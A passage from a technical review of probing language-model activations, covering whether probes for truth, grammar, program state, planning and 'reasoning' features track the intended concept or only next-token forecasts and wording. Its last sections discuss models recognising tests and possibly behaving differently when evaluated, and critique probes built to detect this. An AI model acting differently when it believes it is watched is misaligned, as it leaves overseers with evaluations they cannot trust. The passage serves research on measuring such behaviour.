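But deletion uses labels from the same kind of dataset as the probe. If the task and concept labels match on every example, deletion removes the same directions whichever property the researcher means to target. Returning the correct labels to the network afterwards can't distinguish the two properties either, because it returns both.

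Only examples on which the concept and the task label differ can separate the two. On MultiNLI, nullspace projection reduced a clean classifier, one known not to use the concept, to guessing in every case except $\kappa = 0.5$, where each value of the concept was equally common with either task label. On the artificial task, accuracy collapsed even at $\kappa = 0.5$, so deleting too much can do harm even when the data are balanced. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing a removal method on a clean classifier first. If that classifier's output also gets worse, or starts to depend on the concept, a similar change in the network under study isn't evidence that the network uses the concept.

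## 2022 to 2026: when the target is close to next-token prediction

Researchers studying language models cannot weaken the link between task and concept as much as Kumar and colleagues could. Writers mostly produce true statements and grammatical sentences, and programmers choose each instruction to suit what the program has done so far. A probe for truth, grammar or program state may therefore succeed only because the activations contain the network's prediction of the next token, or information about how accurate its earlier predictions were.

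But closeness to the training objective is also a reason to expect that the network represents the concept. Let $F$ be the simpler features of a text, such as which words have occurred, and $C$ the intended concept. The best predictor that uses only $F$ has a higher average loss than the best one that uses both, unless $C$ adds nothing. The difference is

$$\mathrm{H}(X_{t+1} \mid F) - \mathrm{H}(X_{t+1} \mid F, C) = I(X_{t+1}; C \mid F).$$

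For example, if two words are equally likely to come next, and knowing $C$ makes one of them 90% likely, then knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about the next word by about 0.53 bits. Training then rewards the network for working out the concept, or something else that improves the prediction as much.

This argument has limits, because the network needs only the distinctions that change its predictions and may merge cases that the concept distinguishes. It also may not need those distinctions at the position the probe examines. A recurrent network that balances parentheses has to carry the nesting level forward in $H_t$, whereas a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens and compute it later.

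### Truth or likelihood

By 2023 several groups had trained probes that separated true statements from false ones in a language model's activations. The obvious rival explanation is likelihood. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also more probable as text than the same sentence with "Japan". A probe that recovers only how well the last word fitted the model's forecast would label both sentences correctly. Adding "not" reverses the relation:

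| Statement | True | Likely as text |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A likelihood probe gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between truth and log probability in Llama-2-70b. It was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89, respectively, for the negated versions.

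Levinstein and Herrmann had already tested Azaria and Mitchell's early truth probes on statements containing "not", and Marks and Tegmark report that the probes failed. Accuracy well below 50% on these statements would suggest that the probes were tracking likelihood, but accuracy near 50% might only mean that they had not learned what "not" does.

Marks and Tegmark tested likelihood more directly with 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in the token that an earlier Llama model ranked as either the most likely or the 100th most likely to come next. Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending did well on the plain translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but did worse than guessing on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. The activations therefore contain information relevant to truth that a probe for likely text doesn't capture.

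Probes fitted to comparisons of numbers scored above 95% on the translations in the two larger models. This transfer between such different topics is impressive, but likelihood could still explain it, given the correlation of 0.95. Better evidence came from adding negated city statements to the training data, which improved accuracy mainly on negated translations. In the combined city data, no weighted sum of "likely" and "contains *not*" classifies all four rows of the table correctly, because "not" reverses what likelihood implies about truth. A linear probe that handles both kinds of statement must therefore rely on activations in which the network has already combined the two features.

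In early layers of Llama-2-13b, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated ones, as one would expect if the activations followed the association between a city and a country. The two directions then became roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned.

Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along the probes' directions while the model judged translations as TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements as it normally treated true ones, or the reverse. In Llama-2-13b, the direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The direction from the likelihood data still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation of 0.95 in these translations may be responsible.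 Negated translations would make a better test, because a direction for close association should push the model towards FALSE on them, while a truth direction should still push it towards TRUE.

Marks and Tegmark compute these directions by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, a method they call mass-mean probing. It avoids some distortions of logistic regression but doesn't remove confounds, because the averages also differ in any feature the model represents that accompanies truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

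### Unfamiliar wording and persuasive conversations

Most tests of this kind fit a probe to one dataset and try it on another, so a failure may come from the probe rather than the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted new probes after every change to the text. They added typos, negated statements, rearranged word order or translated the text into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the resulting text was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. On simple, unaltered statements, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and the answers of Llama 3.1 8B itself all had an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three became less accurate as perplexity rose, and the model's own answers declined fastest. The same pattern appeared in four model families.

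Within each altered dataset, the true and false statements had undergone the same kind of change. The decline therefore shows that whatever separates true from false statements is clearest in familiar wording, not that the probes detect likelihood. Some of the loss may come from the alterations, since a typo in a city's name can make a statement hard to understand. But separation also declined on exam questions that the model had answered correctly.

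A conversation can change which answer is likely without changing the facts or the question. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. After a conversation about chakras, the model's accuracy on questions about them fell from 77.8% to 0%. A conversation about consciousness lowered accuracy on that subject from 86.4% to 36.4%. In both cases, the factual and non-factual answers swapped positions along the direction. Accuracy on general facts stayed at 95.0%, so the model had not become unreliable in general.

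Such a direction can't be tracking facts about the world in every context. It may follow the answer that the model is now likely to give, or what counts as true in the conversation, and a model needs both to predict dialogue well. A lie detector would have to work in conversations where either of these differs from the facts, so finding a direction that separates true from false answers in an empty context is not enough.

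Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why predicting text can produce a truth direction in the first place. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Suppose half of all documents are reliable and contain 90% true statements, while the rest contain only 10%. After one true statement, the next is true with probability

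$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

A model choosing between a true and a false continuation then has 0.68 bits of uncertainty instead of 1. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on data with this kind of pattern. The transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones, and this separation lowered its loss. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models.

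This makes a real representation of truth more plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the probe finds likelihood instead. If documents contained only statements without negation, a model could estimate a document's reliability by whether each stated fact matched its prediction. Negation again separates truth from likelihood, because "Paris is not in Japan" is true in a reliable document even though "Japan" is an unlikely word there.

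### Grammaticality or string probability

Researchers usually test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two similar sentences, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Critics object that probability also depends on word frequency, length and plausibility. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) therefore looked for grammaticality in the activations of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

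They used mass-mean probes on the last hidden layer, mostly at the sentence's final punctuation mark. Before fitting the probes, they subtracted each token's average activation to remove the input confound. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Probes trained on example sentences from linguistics succeeded on 13.4% of 67 English grammar datasets in the smallest model and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. In a separate experiment, probes correctly found nothing at the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical.

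String probability was among the properties they controlled:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shared words and similarity of activations | Remove their contribution to accuracy by regression | Accuracy stays well above that for shuffled labels |
| String probability | Fit probes to data in which probability favours the ungrammatical sentences | Average accuracy falls by at most 3.19 points in any model |
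| Plausibility | Test on sentences whose verbs have unsuitable subjects or objects | Accuracy falls by 1.06 points on average |
| Truth, plausibility, imageability and similar influences on acceptability | Remove their directions from the grammar probe | Little change, except in some small models |

For the probability test, the probe was trained on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%, then evaluated on a different dataset with the usual relation between grammar and probability. A probe that had learned only probability would treat improbable sentences as grammatical, so it should score at or below chance on the second dataset. Mass-mean probing makes the test stricter because the probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. If string probability had a strong direction of its own, that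 difference would include it, and it would interfere even with a real grammar signal. Scores fell only slightly, which suggests that string probability contributed little.

The losses need to be judged against the probes' modest accuracies. Successful English probes averaged 66.6% in the five strongest models, so a loss of three points would be a noticeable part of their advantage over guessing. A sentence's total probability also doesn't capture every way prediction can go wrong. A grammatical sentence may be improbable because it contains several rare words, and an ungrammatical one may be probable overall but contain a single word that clashes with its context. The control would not remove a record of such local surprises. To exclude it, researchers would have to match the sentences for how unexpected each word is given its usual frequency, as well as for total probability.

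Li and Kim also tested whether the probes or the models' own probabilities better identified the grammatical sentence in a pair. The probabilities were more accurate in small models, by up to 13.4 points, but the probes were more accurate in some larger models, by up to 6.89 points. The two methods also did best on different kinds of error. These differences are evidence against the idea that the probes merely recover string probability. Li and Kim don't claim to know why predicting text would produce a general grammar direction. They suggest checking whether ungrammatical sentences tend to occur together in training data, which would extend Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation to grammar.

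### Program state or program text

A program has an exact meaning, so researchers can change that meaning while keeping the text the same. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) generated 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program had six to ten instructions. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer to predict the text, in which each program came after five pairs of grids showing the world before and after it ran, but never the states in between.

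By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications. Jin and Rinard probed the model's activations as it wrote programs, testing for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They took the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

The rival explanation is that the activations contain only the initial grids and a list of instructions, and that the probe learns to run the program. Random labels can't test this, because they destroy the rules by which instructions combine. Jin and Rinard instead gave the instructions new meanings, calculated the states that the same programs would then produce, and fitted new probes to the original activations:

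| Instruction in the text | Original effect | "Flip" effect | "Adversarial" effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| putMarker | Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |
| turnRight | Turn right | Turn left | Move forward |
| turnLeft | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| move | Move forward | Move forward | Turn left |

Suppose a robot facing north, with no obstacles nearby, receives "turnRight, move". Under the original meanings it ends one square to the east, facing east. Under the flipped meanings it ends one square to the west, facing west, and under the adversarial ones it is one square to the north, facing west. If the activations merely list the instructions, a probe should learn any of these interpretations about equally well. If the network has computed the original state, a probe for another state has to translate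 from it or start again from whatever record of the instructions remains. These are the combined accuracies, in per cent:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did better with the original meanings than with the flipped ones. For the linear probe, this lead grew as the model got better at writing correct programs. Early in training, the model at one point answered every specification with nine pickMarker instructions. Probes scored highly in this period because the programs were so repetitive, but they did so under both sets of meanings, so the apparent finding disappeared when the two were compared.

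The test also controls for part of the objective confound. Jin and Rinard paired each state with the activations from which the model was about to output the latest instruction, so the state already reflected the model's forecast. The new probes used the same activations and instructions, so they had equal access to that forecast.

However, the comparison is not perfectly even. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, compared with two under the original ones, so its direction is harder to calculate from the list of instructions. The flipped meanings avoid this problem, but they mostly produce a mirror image of the original path. A probe could easily calculate the mirrored state from the original one, which may be why the difference is small. The prompt also shows the grid after the program has run, and therefore where the robot should end up under the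 original meanings but not under the new ones. This could help the original probe even if the network had computed no intermediate states.

The larger probes' accuracies also show how much such a classifier can do by itself or by translation. With two hidden layers, the probe reached 80.6% on states that the model would not be expected to represent, compared with 82.3% on the original states. Only this difference of 1.7 percentage points supports the claim that the model tracks the original state. The linear probe's difference is more than three times as large.

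### Planning or overlap with the present prediction

Jin and Rinard's largest probe predicted the robot's state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy. Someone who knew the current state and assumed it would not change would score 75.6%. They read this as a sign that the model encodes what it intends to write. Probes on ordinary language models can also predict tokens beyond the next one, but the model need not be preparing for those tokens. In a text about cooking, for example, the information that helps predict the next word also helps predict later ones.

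Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the network computes information at position $i$ because it will be useful at later positions, even though it doesn't help the current prediction. Under *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only information that helps the current prediction, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

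Training can encourage pre-caching because later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, the total gradient is

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. *Myopic training* leaves these terms out. The network can still use earlier activations, but training no longer adjusts them to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap.

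They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ never affects the output at position $n$, but computing it there makes the later sum much easier. A linear probe can't calculate it from $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear relation. Linear probes could still recover it after the first layer of the normally trained network, even at $p = 0.01$, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten outputs will depend on it. At this $p$, the scaled loss was 0.096 after normal training and 1.10 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

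In English text the gap was small. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a network to predict only the present token while using the normal network's earlier activations. Its loss was 3.26, so the normal network lost very little accuracy on the present token by computing features for later ones. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. In larger models from the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important.

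Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear where it has no use. Their small models trained on children's stories had losses of 2.53 and 3.29, a much larger myopia gap than GPT-2's. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well after both kinds of training. Predicting the immediate next token was evidently enough for the models to learn these concepts, as the argument from prediction would suggest.

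They also examined features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma 2. To estimate how much a feature served later predictions, they deleted it and compared the change in the model's later predictions with the change in its next one. Features with more influence on later predictions contributed less to a linear map that predicted tokens up to five places ahead. A probe's success at predicting later tokens is therefore poor evidence of planning, since the probe seems to draw mainly on features that serve the model's next prediction.

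### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets offer a better test, because the rhyme comes several words after the line break and the first word of the new line rarely predicts it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line.

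Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with interventions in three families of open models. They trained a probe at the line break to predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later on average. It did far better than probes on general text, which at that distance did no better than predictions from word frequencies. In the largest models of all three families, it also did better than a probe at the next position. In Gemma 3, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

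But the rhyme also depends on a word just before the line break, and attention can copy information about that word forward whether or not anything later uses the copy. Ma and Rui therefore replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this made the second line follow the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although replacing the activations at the rhyming word itself worked well at every layer. These two models apparently attended directly to the rhyming word when they generated the rhyme. The experiment can't rule out that the copy at the line break serves as a backup, since the original word remained available.

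Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning only if information about the goal influences both the goal word and the choice of earlier words that make the goal word more likely. It reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's results if most of these models keep the relevant information at the rhyming word. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that activations at paragraph breaks in Llama 3.2 3B reveal about as much of the coming paragraph as its first five to ten tokens do. That result comes from decoding, so breadcrumbs could explain it.

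### Observations that separate concept from forecast

The two explanations make different predictions when the concept and the forecast vary separately:

| Observation | If the activations carry only the forecast | If the network represents the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The concept changes and the forecast stays the same | The probe's answer stays the same | The probe's answer changes |
| The forecast changes and the concept stays the same | The probe's answer changes | The probe's answer stays the same |
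| Someone alters the direction where the likely answer is wrong | The output moves with likelihood | The output moves with the concept |

A crossed design provides the first two kinds of case. None of these comparisons can be made when the concept and the forecast determine each other, as in DeepBase's null result for nesting level. A network may also represent a concept but use it only where the concept affects predictions, which would give intermediate results.

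Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves in random games of Othello, where the correct prediction depends only on which moves are legal. In any position, some squares don't affect which moves are legal. A network that represented only its prediction would have no information about these squares beyond what can be inferred from the legal moves. Linear probes recovered the state of these squares better than chance, but consistently less well than that of squares that did affect the next move, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

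The researchers then repeated the training run and traced what each part of the gradient contributed. The gradient from the current prediction helped the network represent the relevant squares, but its effect on the irrelevant ones was indistinguishable from zero. The network's representations of the irrelevant squares came from later predictions and from weights shared across positions. An average score for the whole board would hide this difference, so it would not show how much of the network's knowledge of the board depends on the next move.

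## 2021 to 2026: rewriting text so that wording and concept come apart

In Othello, some squares are part of the board state but have no effect on the next move. Ordinary text rarely offers such cases, because people choose words to suit their meaning. Researchers who want to separate wording from concept therefore have to write the examples themselves. DeepBase did something similar by swapping one symbol for another, but these researchers rewrite whole sentences.

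Researchers can use rewritten text to test an existing probe or to train a new one. If they fit a probe on ordinary text and test it on rewritten text, the drop in its score indicates how much it relied on the usual wording. If they fit a new probe on text in which wording and concept already vary separately, its score indicates how well a probe can predict the concept from the activations. The two results can differ. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would be enough, so a large drop in the first test doesn't mean that the network doesn't represent the concept.

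### Nonsense words in real sentences

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes for sentence structure get help from meaning. In "the hungry dog ate the bone", anyone who knows that dogs get hungry and eat bones can guess which words belong together. The paper therefore used sentences like "The slithy toves did gyre", from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", whose grammar is clear although their main words mean nothing.

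Both probes in the study were trained to recover the parse tree, which links each word to the one it depends on, but not the direction or grammatical type of the links. The *structural probe* estimates the number of links between each pair of words in a sentence, and is scored by the rank correlation between estimated and true distances. The *perceptron probe* learns distances from which a standard algorithm can rebuild the tree, and is scored by the percentage of correct links.

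Hall Maudslay and Cotterell fitted the probes on 9,444 ordinary English sentences. They tested them on 1,398 others, in which they replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that look English. Each invented word had the same detailed part of speech as the original and a suitable regular ending, and words like "the" and "of" were unchanged. The parse trees remained correct, so this is a baseline perturbation, which changes the wording but not the label.

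The probes did worse on the nonsense sentences for all three networks (large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 percentage points, though on BERT it still led by 20.4 points over a probe that received only each word's fastText vector and position. But the structural probe's lead over the most common tree for each sentence length fell from 0.078 to only 0.037 on BERT and from 0.074 to only 0.017 on RoBERTa. On GPT-2, it did slightly worse than a rule that links every word to the next one (0.580 against 0.584).

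Such simple rules do well partly because the target trees leave out the direction and type of each link. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-2}$ possible trees of this kind, which is only 125 for five words, and some of those are far more common than others. With directions and 36 types of link, a five-word sentence would have $5 \times 125 \times 36^4$ possible trees, or just over a billion.

The two test sets differ in more than meaning. Language models often split unfamiliar words into several tokens, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the activations for the first token. BERT and RoBERTa use text in both directions, so those activations can reflect the word's ending. GPT-2 uses only the text up to that token, so its activations may lack information that the ending provides, such as whether the word is plural. GPT-2's poor result could therefore come partly from the choice of token.

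Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about what the networks encode, because the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes. A fair test of the networks would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words for that. The experiment does show that a good score on ordinary sentences overstates how much these probes depend on syntax.

### "Reasoning" latents and the words that activate them

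The same problem arises when researchers search for a concept without training a classifier. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active latents. To find latents for reasoning, researchers commonly compare step-by-step solutions with other text and keep the latents whose activity differs most. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait", "let" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the selected latents respond to reasoning or to these words.

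They first repeated the usual selection. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation anywhere in a text and compared the averages for reasoning and other text using Cohen's $d$,

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. They kept the 100 latents with the highest values. The reasoning texts were solutions to difficult maths problems or explained answers to general questions, and the rest came from a broad collection of web text. The two groups therefore also differed in topic and style. Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations, which varied the model, the layer and the set of reasoning texts.

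For the next step, called token injection, they found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. They put three such tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace other words. They also inserted short sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. A latent that tracks reasoning should hardly respond, because a web page with three added tokens still contains no reasoning. Cohen's $d$ between the altered and original texts determined the latent's class. The last two columns give the number of latents out of 100 in two configurations with maths solutions, which mark the ends of the range:

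| Class | Effect of inserting tokens | Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 23 | 58 |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 6 | 13 |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 16 | 19 |
| Context-dependent | Smaller or not significant | 55 | 10 |

Across the 22 configurations, between 45% and 90% of the latents fell into the first three classes. This range favors the token explanation, because Ma and colleagues classed each latent by its strongest response to any kind of insertion and counted even small effects. In the 14 configurations for their three main models, counting only large effects would give a range of 23% to 66%.

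A small $d$ also doesn't show that tokens explain most of what a latent does, because $d$ measures the response against normal variation in web text, and the same latent might respond much more strongly to reasoning. On average, though, injecting tokens had about as large an effect as the original contrast between reasoning and other text. The mean $d$ for a configuration was between 0.52 and 1.47 after token injection, and between 0.68 and 1.04 for the original contrast in the main models. For many latents, a few words were evidently enough to reproduce the difference that led to their selection.

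Ma and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the context-dependent latents. Given texts that activated a latent, Gemini proposed what the latent might detect and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half of its highest level on the original examples. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to less than 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with feedback after each attempt. No latent qualified as a genuine detector of reasoning, and Gemini classed 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

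The result of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a persistent search may find counterexamples for almost any detector. Running the same search on latents for an undisputed concept would show how often a good detector passes. The paraphrases are stronger evidence, because a latent can't be tracking reasoning on its own if it is almost inactive when the same reasoning is reworded. Information about reasoning could still be spread over many latents, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

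They also offer a theoretical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour single words. In their simplified model, the activations during reasoning are

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random component, different in each piece of reasoning and spread over $k - 1$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. The autoencoder chooses latent values $z$ that minimise $\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. If the directions in $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1, this moves every component towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and deletes those smaller than that.

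Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $k - 1 = 100$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other components have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.2 deletes about 95% of them, and the bound in the paper implies that at most 5.4% of their expected squared length survives. The cue and the other components were equally large at the start, but little besides the cue remains. However, the model assumes that $g$ averages zero, so different pieces of reasoning have no direction in common apart from the cue. A single latent for reasoning would need a shared direction, and we can't tell from this calculation whether real networks have one.

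In a small experiment, the researchers amplified three of the latents while Gemma 3 12B answered difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one latent and to 20.2% for another, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the researchers describe the results as minimal changes or degradations. The intervention probably disrupted the output in general, in which case the results are little evidence of what these latents represent.

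### Recognising a test or the format of a test

Language models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, and if they then behave differently, the results are unreliable. Researchers have therefore fitted probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. Most benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as four options labelled A to D, so the probe could detect the format instead of whether the model is being tested.

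Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two properties in a dataset with four parts. The *standard probe* learned only from benchmark questions and free-form chat messages, as in earlier work. The *paired probe* learned from all four parts. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe called "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
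|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation | Free-form | First lines of dialogues from MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment | Free-form | Users' first messages from ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

MuTual is a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue, and ShareGPT is a collection of chatbot conversations. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages for the last row.

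With both formats weighted equally, the standard probe's percentage rises by only 2 points, from 47.3 to 49.4, when the context changes from deployment to evaluation. It rises by 97 points when the format changes from free-form to benchmark. For the paired probe, changing the context shifts the percentage by 96 points, and changing the format shifts it by 3.

The case against the standard probe is strong. Devbunova matched the benchmark questions and chat messages for length, so length doesn't explain why the probe separates them. When the chat messages were rewritten in a formal, academic tone but kept their format, the probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation". The results were nearly the same at the other layers compared.

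The paired probe is a less convincing fix. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The probe's test prompts were a random fifth of the same collection, so it could have succeeded by detecting which dataset each prompt came from. If the split put a chat message in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set, their shared subject matter would also have helped.

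The MuTual result raises the same suspicion. The opening lines of everyday conversations give no sign of a test, yet the probe classified all of them as "evaluation". These lines were also shorter than the other prompts. When Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, neither probe classified any of them as "evaluation". The paired probe therefore detected free-form test prompts from a dataset it was trained on, but not those from AdvBench or HarmBench.

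Geometry is another reason for doubt. If the activations for the four parts form compact clusters whose centres don't lie in one plane, a linear probe can fit any labelling of the parts. One way to test the repair would be to give the first and third rows of the table the same label and the other two rows the opposite label. No sensible concept has those labels, so if a probe learned them equally well, that would show that the datasets are merely easy to tell apart. A better test would be to fit the probe on some datasets and test it on others in all four combinations of context and format.

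Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four-part dataset to examine language models' own answers. The best of 37 models distinguished evaluation from deployment with an AUROC of 0.714 on chat transcripts, but the best of 32 reached only 0.622 on the crossed prompts. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is no better than guessing, because it mostly classified by format. This supports Devbunova's diagnosis, but the evidence has the same weakness as the dataset, since even a model that judged as well as possible from the text would have no reason to call a MuTual opening line a test.

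### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Other researchers build the probe by applying mass-mean probing to prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe normal use. Studies have used the resulting scores to investigate whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël (2026) examined how much the answer depends on the wording of the announcements in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*.

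Noël wrote six descriptions of evaluation and six of deployment, combined them in all 36 ways, and placed identical tasks after them. For each combination, a model's score was

$$\max_\ell\,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert,$$

the best separation at any layer $\ell$ on a fixed set of 400 prompts. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three combinations. The evaluation prompts were the same in all three and described an oversight team that was watching the session:

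| Description of deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models appear to recognise tests better under the first description but worse under the third. Over all 36 combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and Noël found that both results lie within this range.

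With only four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 36 do, about as many as chance would produce. When Noël split the test prompts into random halves, the 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.776 with those from the other, so the slopes aren't just noise from the choice of test prompts. They could still depend on peculiarities of these four models, but the sign also varied with the wording in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

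A calculation from the theory of psychological testing shows what would help. With $k$ combinations of descriptions and $n$ groups of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$\frac{M}{M + D/k + P/n + E/(kn)}.$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models that holds for all descriptions and test prompts, $D$ is the part that depends on the descriptions, $P$ is the part that depends on the test prompts, and $E$ is the rest. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from the models. The usual design, with one combination of descriptions, had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited descriptions would raise it to 0.541. These estimates also rest on four models, and Noël found different values in the other two families, though none were near the conventional standard of 0.80.

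The 400 test prompts were also confounded, because the "testing" prompts were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. To see how well a direction without the intended content would score, Noël randomly swapped the two sides of each prompt pair from one of the published studies. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A score far above zero on these test prompts is therefore weak evidence that the original directions contained anything about evaluation, though this result doesn't prove that they contained nothing about it.

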